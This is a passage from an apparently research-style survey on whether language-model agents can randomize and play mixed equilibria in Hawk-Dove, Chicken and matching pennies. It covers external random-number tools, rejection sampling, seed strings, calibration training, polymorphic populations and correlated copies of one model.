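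### A random number on request

Foster repeated the stated-probability task and the matching-pennies game with a tool that returns a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision. Foster told them that the tool was available if they found it useful and let them decide how to use the numbers.

In the stated-probability task, the tool reduced the models' average error over the nine targets from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0. Most of the remaining error was due to chance, because even a perfect randomizer would show an error of about 2.5 points in the commercial models' samples and 1.3 points in the larger samples from the open-weight models. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter without the tool, but with it chose that letter in 663 of 3,840 replies, compared with the 666 that exact mixing would give.

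Four of the six models drew a number every time, and the other two almost always did. They usually chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Gemma 4's choices followed this rule 99 percent of the time at unequal odds, and the other models' choices followed it in at least 98 percent of all their draws. So these models can draw a number, apply the rule and act on the result once someone else has set the probability.

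The game is harder because nobody tells the model to randomize or what probability to use. The table shows how often each model drew a number when Row had a large prize (k = 4 or 8). It also shows the average error in percentage points across both roles and all three values of k, and the extra earnings of an opponent who had studied the model's choices, as a percentage of the equilibrium payoff.

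| Model | Drew a number, k = 4 and 8 (%) | Error without tool | Error with tool | Opponent's gain with tool (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 17.3 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 19.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 11.1 |

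Only Haiku came about as close to equilibrium as exact mixing would. The opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were within the range expected by chance, but the other four models could still be exploited.

A model that can use a tool may still not use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of decisions when k was 2 and the payoffs favoured neither action. When the prize was large, it almost never drew one, and as Row it kept choosing Top at least 96 percent of the time.

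Other models drew a number and still missed the equilibrium. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron drew a number in 94 percent of decisions but chose Left 31 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent in equilibrium. Gemini, as Column, drew a number in 422 of its 720 decisions at k = 4 and k = 8. Applying the equilibrium cutoff to those draws would have produced about 89 choices of Left, but Gemini chose Left only 14 times in all 720 decisions, so it must often have used a much lower cutoff or ignored the number.

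These results may also overstate how often models would randomize on their own, since offering a random number hints at using it. In Hawk-Dove, most models seem to produce an argument for yielding, so many might never request a random number.

### Deciding to randomize

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, made randomizing easier still by giving models a randomly chosen move. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins a point. In equilibrium, both pick at random from the horses they have left. Before each choice, the software drew one of a model's remaining horses at random and showed it only to that model, so the model only had to decide whether to use it.

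Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent, under three versions of the instructions. One version framed the game as an old Chinese tale about winning a race by cunning, one gave only the rules, and one stated that picking at random is an equilibrium. When told that random picking is an equilibrium, the three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) tended to follow the random suggestions when they played each other. The two weaker models kept to their own patterns under all three versions.

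When the stronger models faced a weaker one, they dropped the suggestions and exploited its habits, which is the right way to play against a predictable opponent. But following a suggestion that a model has been told is optimal is much easier than recognizing that a game calls for randomizing. In the version with the tale, o4-mini at first guessed that random play was the equilibrium but later rejected that guess. A model that tends to accept any suggestion would also appear willing to randomize on Yang's measure.

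### Converting a supplied number or computing one

An agent without a tool can still receive a random number in its prompt. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a choice. To choose among seven colours, for example, a model would divide the range into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and pick the colour whose part contained the number.

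When given the numbers, models with at least 4 billion parameters converted them into digits that passed the test for uniformity, which every model had failed without them. The two smaller models still failed. The largest model also chose correctly among four directions with unequal probabilities, one of them 40 percent. Applying a cutoff is therefore easy for a model of moderate size.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the program for a pseudo-random generator and a seed, and had them work out the output by hand, with no way to run the code. A simple generator multiplies its current number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. Qwen3-8B got the same digit as the real program 97.5 percent of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3 percent. When a task needed a second number from the same generator, the models often failed because the multiplications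 had become too large.

This method requires a long calculation for every choice, and each call needs a new seed from outside the model. When the models picked the seeds themselves, they picked some more often than others, so their choices were biased again.

Letting the model run code has a similar weakness. The Gemini models wrote code that drew a random number without setting a seed, but the software environment apparently used the same seed for every run, so separate calls kept returning the same values. Telling the models to seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line of code that sets the seed. Calls made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

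A repeated seed would be especially harmful in Hawk-Dove if two copies of one agent met. If both used the correct cutoff of 0.4 but received the same number, they would always choose the same action. They would both play Hawk 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if their draws were independent. Each would average a payoff of 0 instead of 0.6, even though each played Hawk at the correct rate.

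### Rejection sampling in words

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, so that a language model does part of it. A program tosses a fair coin to propose one of two actions, and the model decides whether to accept the proposal. If the model rejects it, the program tosses again.

To reach a Hawk rate of 40 percent, the model should accept every proposed Dove and two thirds of the proposed Hawks. On average, six proposals contain three Doves and three Hawks. The model accepts all three Doves and two of the Hawks, so two out of five accepted actions are Hawk.

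Models are bad at choices like accepting with a probability of two thirds, but the coin limits the error. A model that accepted every proposal would play Hawk 50 percent of the time, only ten percentage points above the target. By contrast, when models are asked directly to choose an action with a 40 percent probability, they almost never choose it.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from 19.6 percentage points when they asked it directly to 6.0 points with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would still average an error of about 3 points. Error also fell for three other models, in most cases by more than half.

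Some of this improvement comes from the coin alone. A model that always did whatever was likelier would have an average error of 25 points when asked directly, but only about 14 points if it accepted or rejected proposals by the same rule. Llama 3.1's error was much lower than 14 points, so its decisions to accept must have varied in roughly the right way. The wording of the task also helped. When the researchers removed the coin and proposed the same outcome every time, the model's error was still only about 12 points.

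Xiao and colleagues argue that the outside coin isn't essential, since the program could propose each action in half of the prompts according to a fixed plan. That would get the frequencies right, but an opponent who knew the plan could predict a Dove whenever the program was about to propose one. With a real coin, the method needs about 1.2 calls per choice for a Hawk rate of 40 percent and up to 2 for rates near 0 or 100 percent.

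### Random strings written by the model

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string, without using any outside number. Many models add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum and take the remainder. To play Hawk 40 percent of the time, a model could divide by 5 and play Hawk if the remainder is 0 or 1. The codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243 and leave a remainder of 3, so the model would play Dove.

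This can work even if the model favours some characters, because adding many characters evens out the remainders. Misaki and Akiba proved an upper bound on the remaining bias when the characters are independent. If each character's remainder has a total variation distance of 0.2 from uniform, each further character multiplies the bound by 0.4, and after ten characters it is about 0.0001.

When five models simulated a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, the string method reduced the distance between their answers and the target by 85 to 98 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a real pseudo-random generator. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using the method roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all earlier moves, but the model could not.

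The proof depends on the characters being independent, and in practice they may not be. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2" in several separate runs. If a whole string repeats, the model takes the same action again. Misaki and Akiba acknowledge that a model can also spoil the method by using only the first character. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong.

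Guo and colleagues proposed dual-seed comparison in August 2026 to cancel the bias in the characters. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one. It compares the shuffled strings position by position, writing 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 elsewhere. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 2¹⁶ to get a number between 0 and 1. An agent in the running example would play Hawk if that number is below 0.4.

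The comparison works because a model that produces the character "7" too often does so equally in both strings, so neither string is more likely to have the higher code. Ties break this symmetry slightly because they always count as 0. A model that used only 29 characters, all equally often, would tie about once in 29 comparisons, which would raise the Hawk rate from 40 to about 42 percent.

The researchers tested five models on five continuous distributions. For each combination, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative frequencies of the model's samples and those of the target. Dual-seed comparison had the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations. For uniform numbers, its gap was 8 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 33 and 72 when the models gave a number directly. A Hawk rate based on those numbers could be wrong by at most that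 gap. With samples of 200, even a perfect generator would have an average gap of about 6 points.

The comparison with String Seed of Thought is less fair, because that method was designed for choosing among a few options, not for sampling from continuous distributions. Most of the remaining error in dual-seed comparison came from the strings, and using strings generated by a program reduced it. The method also requires many extra tokens and accurate arithmetic. Guo and colleagues warn against using it for security, since an adversary who knows enough about the prompt and the system could predict the strings.

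### Training a model to sample

Developers could also train the model itself to give each action the right probability. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, compared two ways of fine-tuning 12 open-weight models to answer requests for one random number from a named distribution. If the task were instead to choose Hawk 40 percent of the time and Dove 60 percent, the first method would adjust the model until it gave those probabilities to the two words. The second would train it on many example answers, 40 percent of them Hawk.

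Both methods typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of what it had been on 12 kinds of distribution left out of the training, including a two-way choice with a stated probability. The training also made other random answers more varied. When the researchers repeatedly asked Qwen3-14B for things such as a random city or animal, the first method raised the share of distinct answers from 11 percent to 49 percent. But the models got worse at arithmetic problems, and several of the smaller ones lost general ability.

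These gains may not carry over to an agent that reasons during a game. Baldelli and colleagues turned reasoning off during training and named the distribution in the request, so the models didn't have to choose a mix and couldn't reason their way to a single action. They note that when the distribution is known, an ordinary random number generator is exact and takes less compute. They see training as more useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

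### Does a model with a coin randomize?

Guo and colleagues object that a model needing an external randomizer has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". Xiao and colleagues make the related point that researchers still learn something by testing whether models can do arithmetic without a calculator.

The objection is reasonable if the question is what a model can do unaided, but it doesn't show that an agent with a device fails to play a mixed strategy. A mixed strategy requires only that the player have some randomizing device and stick to its result. People rely on such devices too. When Yang tried the horse game with a human opponent, that person lost consistently at first, then started using prime numbers to help choose horses and caught up. Gu and colleagues note that conventional reinforcement-learning agents also draw their actions from a sampler outside the agent.

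Methods in which the model writes its own string also depend on an outside random generator. The strings differ from run to run mainly because the software draws each token at random, and at temperature zero a model would normally write the same string every time. Calculating an action from the string lets the model control the probabilities, but a supplied random number gives it the same control with much less computation.

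A model deserves more credit if it works out the cutoff, V/C, itself than if the user specifies a value such as 0.4, because it then selects the mix as well as implementing it. Haiku came close to doing both in Foster's game.

### Why an indifferent player would obey the coin

Suppose an agent expects its opponent to play Hawk 40 percent of the time, so that Hawk and Dove have the same expected payoff. If it then draws 0.2, which means Hawk, it loses nothing by playing Dove instead, so the payoffs give it no reason to follow the draw.

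When an agent expects the same payoff from fighting and yielding, any other consideration can decide its choice. Some models in Foster's game broke such ties by choosing the action with the higher joint earnings for the players. In Hawk-Dove, joint earnings are higher on average if the agent yields, so an agent that breaks ties this way would yield even when the random draw selected fighting.

An agent that always gives some weight to the other player's payoff is effectively playing a different game. If both players count the other's payoff at a tenth of their own, the mixed equilibrium has a Hawk rate of about 33 percent. They would again be indifferent at that rate, and the same problem would return.

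One possible answer is for the agent to commit to obeying the draw before making it. This makes sense in matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. But it doesn't support the 40 percent mix in Hawk-Dove, where an agent that can commit openly does best by committing to always fight.

The problem doesn't arise in evolutionary theory because the players don't need reasons for their choices. If animals inherit a tendency to fight 40 percent of the time, they follow it without comparing payoffs.

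An instruction can do the same for a language model. Foster's models almost always followed the random number when the task specified the probabilities, but several declined or ignored it when they had to decide whether to randomize. Foster therefore recommends that users who know the right mix specify it and supply the randomizer. In Hawk-Dove, that means telling the agent to play Hawk whenever the number is below V/C, even if it can think of a reason to yield.

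## Can many sampled runs stand in for one agent that mixes?

An agent mixes if it chooses its move using a random number, but evolutionary theory also allows for a mixed population in which no individual mixes. If V/C is 0.4, every animal could fight 40 percent of the time, or 40 percent of the animals could always fight while the rest always yield. Biologists call the second kind of population polymorphic. If a polymorphic population satisfies the theory, the combined moves from many model runs might match the mixed ESS even though no single run mixes.

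### Two populations with the same Hawk rate

In a large population whose members meet at random, a player's chance of facing a Hawk is 0.4 whether the others all mix or divide into Hawks and Doves. Both players fight in 16 percent of meetings, exactly one fights in 48 percent, and neither fights in 36 percent. In the running example, two players have 2 points to share, and a fight costs the pair 5. The mean payoff per player is therefore

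1 − 2.5 × (share of meetings in which both players fight),

which comes to 0.6 in both populations. In the polymorphic one, Hawks and Doves also earn 0.6 each, so neither type spreads at the other's expense.

Polymorphic and mixing populations look different to someone who watches the same individual twice. An animal that fought once will fight again in a polymorphic population, but in a mixing population it next plays Hawk with probability 0.4, whatever it did before. In the polymorphic population, an opponent who remembers individuals can yield to known Hawks and fight known Doves, earning 1.2 on average instead of 0.6. Known Hawks then get 2 every time, while known Doves get nothing. Once individuals have reputations, everyone does better as a Hawk, so the 40/60 split is no longer stable.

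A small population of fixed Hawks and Doves also differs from a group of agents that mix. If four of ten agents are Hawks, 6 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two Hawks, or about 13 percent. If all ten agents instead played Hawk independently with probability 0.4, both would play Hawk in an average of 16 percent of pairs.

Chance can also change which strategies survive in a finite population. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) models a population of pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers who play Hawk with probability V/C. Members meet in random pairs and one replaces the other, with a slight advantage for the strategy that earns more. The overall Hawk rate soon settles near V/C. Many combinations of the three types give that rate, and the population drifts among them until the mixers either take over or die out.

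When V is half of C and the three types start equally common, mixers win only a little more than half the time, though theorists had expected them almost always to win in large populations. Enlarging an already large population does not improve their chances. Mixers earn slightly more than the average whenever chance moves the Hawk rate away from V/C, and this same small gain makes the mix an ESS. Nunn and colleagues also found that a single mixer can invade a population of Hawks and Doves, but Hawks and Doves have almost no chance of displacing an established population of mixers.

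A polymorphic population can also lose one of its types. In simulations for *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, randomly matched agents reached the predicted share of Hawks except when that share was above 90 percent. In those runs, chance eliminated the few Doves, and the Hawks then died out because they lost more from fighting than they gained.

### Definite reasons that opponents cannot see

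Harsanyi's view that players have definite reasons for their choices rests on a 1973 argument known as purification, which adds a small private payoff to the game.

Suppose each player gets something extra from fighting, perhaps because it is hungrier than usual. The extra is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and opponents cannot see it. If opponents fight at rate p, fighting has an ordinary advantage of 1 − 2.5p, so a player should fight whenever its private extra is above 2.5p − 1. In equilibrium, the share of players above that cutoff must itself equal p:

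(1.1 − 2.5p)/0.2 = p.

The solution is p = 0.407. If the extras lie between −0.01 and 0.01 instead, p is 0.401, and it approaches V/C as the extras shrink to zero. Almost no player is indifferent between the two actions, so no player needs a reason to follow a coin flip.

Irrelevant details of a conversation could have the same role for a language model as hunger. If a model fights in some conversations and yields in others, for reasons its opponent cannot see, it may be as hard to predict as a die. But to produce the right mixture, the cutoff also has to change with the payoffs. If C rises to 10, the share of players who fight should fall from 41 to 21 percent, and a habit of picking the first-listed option would not produce that change.

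The private reasons must also be independent. If the same detail makes both players feel bold, they will fight each other.

### How groups of people reach the mixture

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions of Hawk-Dove, seven with 12 students and one with 10. In each two-minute period, players could switch actions whenever they liked and earned points continuously. A Hawk facing a Dove earned 15 and the Dove earned 3, two Doves earned 9 each, and two Hawks earned nothing. These are Hawk-Dove payoffs with V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 points added to every payoff, so the predicted Hawk rate is two thirds.

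For half of each session, everyone played against everyone else. For the other half, the researchers divided the players into two groups, and each player faced only members of the other group. They never told the players which arrangement was in use.

In the single population, the Hawk rate reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two groups, the Hawk rates diverged, and by the end of a period the more aggressive group's rate was about 60 percentage points above the other's. The same comparison in the single population gave 23 points, and chance alone would give about 21.

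Evolutionary theory predicts this separation. Once one group fights more than two thirds of the time, members of the other group earn more by yielding, which makes fighting more profitable for the first group. The process ends with one group all Hawks and the other all Doves. The students separated only partly, but they had fewer costly fights than in the single population, and the gains went mostly to the aggressive group.

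The separation may depend on what players can see. The students saw the average behaviour of everyone they faced. According to *Stable mixing in hawk dove games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, two populations can instead settle into mixing if players occasionally revise their choices based on a few past payoffs. An earlier working paper, *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021), predicts that mixing is likely in experiments where players see only their own opponent's behaviour.

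A group can fight two thirds of the time without each person doing so. The study's *Online Appendices* (2023) define a specialist as a player who spent at least 80 percent of a period on one action. About half the players were specialists, most of them Hawks. The researchers conclude that players did not all follow the same fixed mixed strategy, and Friedman had reached a similar conclusion from other experiments in 1996. The students were not a clean polymorphic population either, with each player keeping to one action, because the non-specialists switched fairly often. In the single population, players who mostly yielded typically did so less than 65 percent of the time.

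Twelve people can reach an equilibrium without anyone mixing. If eight always fight and four always yield, each Hawk faces seven Hawks among 11 opponents (64 percent), few enough that fighting is the better choice. Each Dove faces eight (73 percent), enough that yielding is better.

Feedback helped the students reach the right rate. They could watch their earnings and change strategy within seconds, and any excess of Hawks made yielding more attractive. Language-model runs in separate conversations get no such feedback, so nothing pushes their collective Hawk rate towards V/C, however many runs a researcher collects.

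### What is the population for a language model?

The biological model assumes that members meet at random, choose independently and cannot recognise one another. It also assumes that natural selection corrects the share of Hawks, since Hawks leave fewer offspring when they are too common. Whether a collection of language-model runs satisfies these assumptions depends on what differs between the runs.

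**Repeated calls with one prompt** differ only in the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. We could describe each run as a pure Hawk or Dove whose type depends on its seed, or describe all the runs as copies of one mixer. If each run makes only one decision, the two descriptions make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when a run makes several decisions, because an early argument for yielding may determine all the later decisions.

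Repeated calls can't supply a mixture that the model lacks. If a model fights in 3 percent of runs, a thousand runs will contain about 30 Hawks, whereas the ESS would produce about 400. Combining runs by majority vote distorts even a correct mixture. If each run fought with probability 0.4, the majority of 101 runs would choose Dove about 98 percent of the time. A user would have to pick one run at random to preserve the mixture.

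Different versions of a prompt can produce a real polymorphic population if the model gives a fixed answer to each version. But the experimenter sets the Hawk share by choosing how many runs get each version. The result would apply to deployed agents only if they received the same versions in the same proportions, and if each agent's version were independent of its opponent's and hidden from the opponent.

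A developer could build a polymorphic population with personas, by telling a random 40 percent of agents to fight and the rest to yield. This uses an external randomizer once per agent instead of once per decision, and the agents never have to mix. It works when encounters are anonymous. If opponents can recognise individual agents, they will learn which ones yield, and the owners of those agents will want to change the instruction.

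Different models might also form a mixture, since some nearly always swerve in Chicken and a few often go straight. The overall share of Hawk moves would then depend on how many people used each model. If users switched to whichever model earned more, they would push that share towards V/C, much as natural selection does, but people choose models mainly for other reasons.

A market with two models could also resemble Oprea and colleagues' two groups if users or developers adjusted their agents to earn more. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) studied players who meet members of both their own group and another, and identified three possible patterns. The pattern depends on the share of all meetings that are between the groups. For V = 2 and C = 5, the replicator equations, the standard model of such adjustment,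 predict that both groups fight 40 percent of the time if that share is below 50 percent. Between 50 and 60 percent, one group always yields while the other contains both Hawks and Doves. Above 60 percent, one group always fights and the other always yields.

### When both players choose alike

Independence is the assumption that language models are most likely to violate, because both players may run the same model. Suppose each player fights 40 percent of the time and their choices have correlation r. Both then fight in a share 0.16 + 0.24r of meetings, and the mean payoff is 0.6(1 − r). The Hawk rate is 40 percent in every row of this table:

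| How the choices are related | Both fight (%) | One fights (%) | Neither fights (%) | Mean payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 16 | 48 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 0.3 |
| Always alike | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Never both Hawk | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1 |

Sharing a prompt, like sharing a random seed, can make two copies of a model always choose the same action. Suppose a model always fights on 40 percent of prompts and always yields on the rest. Two copies get an average payoff of 0.6 each when their prompts are drawn separately, but 0 when they share the same prompt.

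Partial mixing on each prompt reduces the loss but does not remove it. If a model fights 70 percent of the time on one prompt and 10 percent of the time on another, and the two prompts are equally common, its pooled Hawk rate is 40 percent. When both players get the same prompt and sample their moves independently, they both fight in (0.7² + 0.1²)/2 = 25 percent of meetings, and the mean payoff is 0.375.

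A researcher who collects single decisions from many prompts and then pairs them at random would calculate a payoff of 0.6. The researcher could easily miss that the same model might get a far lower payoff when two copies meet in the same situation.

The last row of the table requires a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that directs at most one player to fight. Both players would want to follow it. Without a shared signal, aiming for different roles is risky for copies of one agent.

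Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, illustrate the danger with a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 10 in a crash. If each driver looks for an equilibrium in which one goes straight and the other yields, each may pick the one where it goes straight, and they crash. They also point out that agents running the same software may have to use the same strategy. In the running example, if two copies each fight with probability x and draw independently, each averages 1 − 2.5x². This is highest, at 1, when neither ever fights. Always yielding is therefore the best strategy that copies can share, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because either copy would gain by fighting alone.

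### Copies that state their strategies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against copies of themselves in one-shot games, including Chicken, and told each copy that the other player was running the same model. Each copy returned a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated expected payoffs directly from these probabilities, without drawing any actions.

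The benchmark therefore tests selection but not implementation. A model that stated 40 percent Hawk but always played Dove would score the same as one that actually randomized at that rate. This matters because models can describe distributions much better than they can sample from them.

Scores run from −1 for the worst possible joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff. In the running example, two copies that state the ESS would score 0, and two that state 50 percent Hawk would score about −0.11. Two copies that always play Dove would score 1, so a high score in a game like this is not evidence of mixing.

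GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in Chicken, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. The 11 open-weight models ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, with most near zero. A score near zero could mean that a model stated roughly the equilibrium mix, or it could be an average of very different trials. If both copies always yielded in half the trials and always fought in the other half, the model would score exactly 0 in the running example.

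Failing to mix lowered scores more in the benchmark's anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because their copies tended to favour the same action. In a two-action game where the payoffs are equal whichever player takes which action, as long as the actions differ, copies that each stated a 50 percent probability for each action would have scored 0.

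Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games too. Copies that state identical probabilities for two actions can choose different actions at most half the time, so a score this high suggests that they found a way to take different roles. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Players 1 and 2. If those names appeared in the prompts, the copies could have used them to follow a convention instead of mixing.

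### How similar agents should play

Players can also be similar without being exact copies. Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium covers this case. In it, a player who changes strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b.

Suppose both players in the running example fight with probability x, and one of them considers fighting with probability y. That player expects the other to fight with probability z = (1 − b)x + by, and so expects a payoff of

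1 + y − z − 2.5yz.

At equilibrium, no y can do better than x itself, which requires

x = 0.4(1 − b)/(1 + b).

The Hawk rate is the usual 40 percent when b is 0. It falls to about 27 percent when b is 0.2, 13 percent when b is 0.5, and zero for exact copies, where b is 1. For any b below 1, the players still have to mix, because a small chance of being the only Hawk outweighs the even smaller risk that both will play Hawk.

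The similarity b measures how likely the players are to adopt the same strategy. It differs from the correlation r in the table because the players still draw their actions separately. Two agents could both adopt a Hawk rate of 13 percent and still rarely play Hawk at the same time.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational player should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, players should treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, they should ignore that connection unless their choice affects the other player, so the Hawk rate should stay at 40 percent. Language models often take the connection into account. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, and found that the models cooperated as much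 with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

Kundu and colleagues' prompts asked for a probability for each action, so each of their ten samples per decision is a stated strategy. This makes a 10 percent Hawk rate much easier to detect than it would be in ten single choices, but again doesn't test whether a model can act at the rate it states. In their version of Chicken, the equilibrium Hawk rate is 10 percent. Most of the five models stated about that rate when the prompt did not mention similarity, so they could evidently select the right mix in this game.

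Once the prompt gave a similarity score, the models usually said they would always swerve, even at low scores. Under the theory, the Hawk rate should fall much less, from 10 to about 8 percent at a similarity of 0.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and kept a Hawk rate of 10 to 30 percent at scores below 80 percent.

A score of zero had the opposite effect on two models. Gemini 3 Flash raised its Hawk rate to 30 percent and Gemma 4 31B to 100 percent, though in theory it should still be 10 percent. Kundu and colleagues describe a rationale that would support this, namely that going straight is safe because a completely different player won't choose the same action. But the prompt also stated that the other agent saw the same information. Two copies of Gemma with this prompt would both go straight every time and lose 10 points each.

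## What does a Hawk rate show when it is compared with V/C?

Comparing a Hawk rate with V/C can lead to wrong conclusions even when the rate is measured accurately. A model with a rate above V/C is not necessarily aggressive, one with a rate below V/C is not necessarily peaceful, and one whose rate matches V/C is not necessarily playing the equilibrium.

### Matches without mixing

Suppose that V is half of C, so the ESS is to fight half the time. A researcher writes the prompt in 12 versions that differ only in the letters used for the actions and the order of the options, and collects 40 replies to each. The model always fights in six versions and always yields in the other six, so it never varies its answer to the same prompt. Yet its pooled Hawk rate is 240 out of 480, exactly the predicted 50 percent, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of only 4.5 points.

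A chi-square test for a common rate reveals the problem. If all 12 versions shared a Hawk rate of 50 percent, each should produce about 20 Hawks and 20 Doves. Each version instead has 40 of one and none of the other, so it adds 20²/20 + 20²/20 = 40 to the test statistic, for a total of 480. With 12 versions the test has 11 degrees of freedom, so by chance alone the total would be about 11 and would exceed 20 less than one time in 20.

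When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row in Foster's data, with k = 4 and a base prize of $100, it chose Top in all 40 replies to each of the six prompts that listed Top first, and in none of the replies to the other six. Its pooled share of Top was 50 percent, the equilibrium rate. Foster concludes that pooled shares near one half do not indicate mixing, because counterbalancing, which uses each label and listing order equally often, can produce them.

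At k = 2, counterbalancing guarantees that any player would choose Top half the time on average. Swapping both players' actions leaves that game unchanged, so the 12 prompts form pairs with identical text, and the letter that stands for Top in one prompt stands for Bottom in the other. Hawk-Dove lacks this symmetry, but a model that ignores the payoffs and chooses by letter or position will still have a pooled Hawk rate of 50 percent.

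Checking only the listing order can miss a bias toward particular labels. When Nemotron answered immediately, it picked the first-listed action 49.9 percent of the time, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when that action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Across the three models that answered immediately, the test rejected a common rate in 35 of 36 combinations of model, role and prizes at k = 4 and k = 8.

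The test also needs enough replies per prompt. GPT-6 Luna gave only ten replies per version. When it played Column at k = 8 with a $100 base, its share of Left ranged from 0 to 70 percent across the 12 versions. The chi-square was 16.5, and a larger value would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the test did not reject a common rate. With 40 replies per version, the same shares would have given a chi-square of 66, and the test would have clearly rejected a common rate. Passing the test also isn't evidence of mixing, since a model that always yields has the same rate on every prompt.

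An average rate can also be a poor guide to any one agent when agents are assigned different personalities. In *NetworkGames* (2025), such agents yielded in 52.8 percent of Snowdrift decisions on average, with a standard deviation of 31.4 points.

### A player with a threshold

Averaging over different payoffs can be just as misleading, for example when a player always fights if V/C exceeds one half and otherwise always yields. The table compares this player's Hawk rates, in percent, with those of the ESS and of a player who tosses a fair coin whatever the payoffs.

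| Player | V/C = 0.2 | V/C = 0.4 | V/C = 0.6 | V/C = 0.8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed ESS | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Threshold player | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Coin tosser | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three have the same average. The threshold player never mixes, and its rates miss the ESS by an average of 30 points. Those rates still have a correlation of 0.89 with V/C, which would look like strong support for the theory in a published paper.

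Language models could easily behave this way, because two different mistakes lead to the same threshold. A model may calculate V/C correctly but then choose the likelier action instead of randomizing, as models do when a prompt states the probabilities. Or it may skip the equilibrium and assume that the opponent is equally likely to fight or yield. Fighting then has an advantage of (V − C/2)/2, which is positive exactly when V/C is above one half. We therefore can't tell from the model's choices in the standard game whether it failed at implementation (the first mistake) or selection (the second).

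The two mistakes lead to different choices in the earlier example with unequal values, where the resource is worth 4 to the model and 2 to the opponent, C is 5, and the model should still fight 40 percent of the time. A model that calculates this rate and picks the likelier action will yield. If it instead chooses the best response to a coin-tossing opponent, it will fight, because the expected payoff from fighting is then (4 − 2.5)/2 = 0.75 higher than from yielding.

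A model may also match V/C because it remembers the formula. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of recall in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors by changing the payoffs and the names of the actions. A similar test for Hawk-Dove would change what two Doves receive. If they waste the whole prize on display and get nothing, the mixed equilibrium Hawk rate with V = 2 and C = 5 rises from 40 to 57 percent, but a model that uses the remembered formula will still answer 40 percent.

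### Misses with other explanations

A Hawk rate can differ from V/C because the model values the outcomes differently from the numbers in the prompt. Suppose both players add a fraction a of the other's payoff to their own. The mixed equilibrium rate becomes

(V/C) × (1 − a)/(1 + a).

If a is one third, players choose Hawk at half the rate V/C, which is 20 percent in the running example. They have selected the right mix and played it accurately, but for a game whose payoffs differ from those used to calculate V/C.

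Players who count the cost of injury double also fight at half of V/C. Players in Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium do the same when their similarity is one third, because the formula is identical with b in place of a. Varying V and C would not distinguish between generosity, fear of injury and a belief that the opponent thinks the same way, because all three halve the rate at every value of V/C.

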